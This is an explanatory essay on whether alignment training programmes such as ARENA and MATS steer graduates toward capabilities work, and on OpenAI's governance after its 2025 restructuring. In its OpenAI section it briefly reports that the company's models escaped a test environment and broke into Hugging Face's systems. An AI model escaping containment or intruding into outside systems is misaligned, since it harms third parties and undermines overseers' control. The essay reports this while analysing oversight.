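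The remaining conversation was with someone who helped run a training programme for people interested in alignment. It taught PyTorch, another library for building neural networks, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers. jimrandomh asked whether most participants wouldn't go on to work on capabilities. The other person replied that the programme did some screening, and that so little research went into alignment compared with capabilities that adding people to both would improve the ratio. jimrandomh suggested borrowing a curriculum from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. He wanted the programme to teach something other than training Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

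### Does adding people to both sides help?

The programme's defence is arithmetically correct. In an invented example, the world has 100 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers. If three of the programme's ten graduates go into alignment and seven into capabilities, the totals become 103 and 10,007, and the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers moves from 1:100 to about 1:97.

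But almost any programme would pass this test. With these starting numbers, a course that sent 98 of every 100 graduates into capabilities research would still improve the ratio.

The good done by the three alignment researchers outweighs the harm done by the seven capabilities researchers only if one alignment researcher's benefit is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times one capabilities researcher's harm. We can't tell from the change in the ratio whether that is true.

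One version of the defence does. It assumes that dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, and that safety depends on how much alignment research is finished by then. If everyone within each field is equally productive, the amount finished is proportional to the ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers. In the invented example, the seven extra capabilities researchers bring the date forward by 0.07%, or about two and a half days in ten years, but the alignment field still gets almost 3% more done. On these assumptions, one alignment researcher does about 100 times as much good as one capabilities researcher does harm, far more than the 7/3 needed to break even.

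But the assumptions favour the programme. Governments also need time to make laws, and training more alignment researchers doesn't replace the time governments lose. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a bigger field can't finish it proportionally sooner. People who understand the inside of a network may also be unusually good at capabilities work. jimrandomh apparently doubted the value of teaching alignment through Transformers at all, and if the three graduates' later work is useless, no ratio can justify the programme.

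The answer also depends on what the graduates would have done without the programme. If five of the seven capabilities researchers would have entered that field anyway, the programme added only two, and the benefit required of each alignment researcher falls from 7/3 to 2/3 of the harm done by one capabilities researcher. But if two of the three alignment researchers would have entered their field anyway, and all seven capabilities researchers still count against the programme, the benefit required of the remaining alignment researcher rises to 7 times that harm.

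### Where graduates of training programmes work

jimrandomh didn't name the programme, so we can't check what became of its graduates. Other programmes have published figures since. The closest in content is ARENA, a course in London that teaches PyTorch, interpretability and other machine-learning skills. It shares jimrandomh's worry to some extent, as it selects people likely to choose safety over general AI development "despite teaching skills applicable to both".

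Two other sources cover people further along in their careers. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined LinkedIn profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. One was MATS, a research fellowship that also surveyed its own alumni in 2025. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), is useful because its response rate is known.

| Source | People counted | Coverage | Result |
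| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 27 participants | All, at the end of the course | 4 had confirmed safety jobs; 23 were applying or planning to |
| ARENA, early 2026 | 29 participants | All, at the end of the course | 4 were in hiring processes for safety jobs; 24 more were applying or planning to |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 26 participants | All who finished, at the end of the course | 6 had confirmed safety jobs; 19 were in hiring processes, applying or planning to |
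| Clay | 647 profiles | A third to a half of alumni (his estimate) | About 80% in AI safety; about 4.5% at frontier labs but not on safety teams |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 respondents, 106 analysed | Voluntary; no response rate given | 50% to more than 80% at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort |
| *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* | 72 respondents | 46% response rate | 78% in alignment work; 1.4% in capabilities |

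ARENA's surveys have excellent response rates, but they mostly measure people's intentions on the last day of a course. They are also weak evidence that the course put anyone into the field. All six people with confirmed jobs in summer 2026 had their offers before the course began, though two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended.

Clay's figures come closer to answering the question because they show where people actually went. But he produced the 80% quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and he calls it directional. The profiles include some current fellows, who haven't left yet, and people who left the field may be less likely to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Under the extreme assumption that every alumnus missing from his data left the field, the true share would be between 27% and 40%.

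In its 2025 call for applicants, MATS also said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, it warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. In the 2024 survey, the 1.4% working on capabilities was one person. Two more, noted in an erratum, answered too late to be included in the statistics.

Even so, the published figures are much better than the three-to-seven split in the invented example. If all of the remaining 20% in Clay's data worked on capabilities, safety workers would outnumber capabilities researchers four to one. To offset the harm, each safety worker would then need to do only a quarter as much good as each capabilities researcher does harm.

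The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the programmes are selective, and several of Clay's nine train people for policy or journalism, so a less selective coding course in 2022 could have done considerably worse. Second, the "AI safety" category may well include jobs that jimrandomh would have counted as harmful, since MATS's list of employers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Laboratories that call themselves safety-minded

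According to jimrandomh, every organisation the interconnect developers named was a capabilities company that "brands itself based on the small team they have working on alignment". He didn't name the organisations.

A commenter wondered whether OpenAI was one of them, and quoted Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending a year on leave there. Aaronson had been answering questions after *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave just after FTX collapsed. He said he had found his colleagues "extremely serious about safety, bordering on obsessive", and noted that a nonprofit controlled the company and could, at least formally, "hit the brakes". In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Aaronson would rather have OpenAI in the lead than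 the Chinese government or a company devoted to clicks and advertising revenue.

The commenter argued that influential people like Aaronson would probably have disagreed with jimrandomh, so it might be worth trying to persuade them as well. The commenter wasn't really defending OpenAI.

Aaronson and jimrandomh could both be right about the facts, because a company can be full of people who worry about safety and still spend most of its effort making AI more powerful. Aaronson had been there for five months and said his experience was very limited. Preferring OpenAI to its rivals is a reason to want it ahead of them, but not necessarily to speed it up, because the rivals may speed up too. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalled friends in the Bay Area asking how he could "defend that company's existence at all" after its partnership with Microsoft had provoked Google.

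Mission statements do little to distinguish the companies. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three mention the benefit or interests of humanity. The claim that OpenAI's nonprofit can stop the company is more substantial. The nonprofit's board used that power in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within days.

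In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a 26% stake in the company. Before the restructuring, any profit above 100 times investors' original stakes would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The restructuring removed that cap on investors' returns.

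The OpenAI Foundation would keep its control of the board even if it sold its whole stake, because it holds a special class of share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). For now, the stake gives it a strong interest in the company's growth. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). OpenAI presents the stake as a way of keeping the mission and commercial success together, but slowing the company down could also cost the Foundation a great deal of money.

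The power to delay OpenAI's models now belongs to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

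The same group doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time.

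The Foundation is not very separate from the company either. Nine of its 11 directors still sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The Foundation appointed the second of the two who don't, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. He has a background in AI safety.

The power Aaronson described still exists, and it has delayed models. There is no sign that it has changed OpenAI's main business of building and selling more capable AI, and on that point jimrandomh's description fits the company well. The charter's promise to stop and help a rival is still among the principles the company had to adopt in the restructuring. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out.
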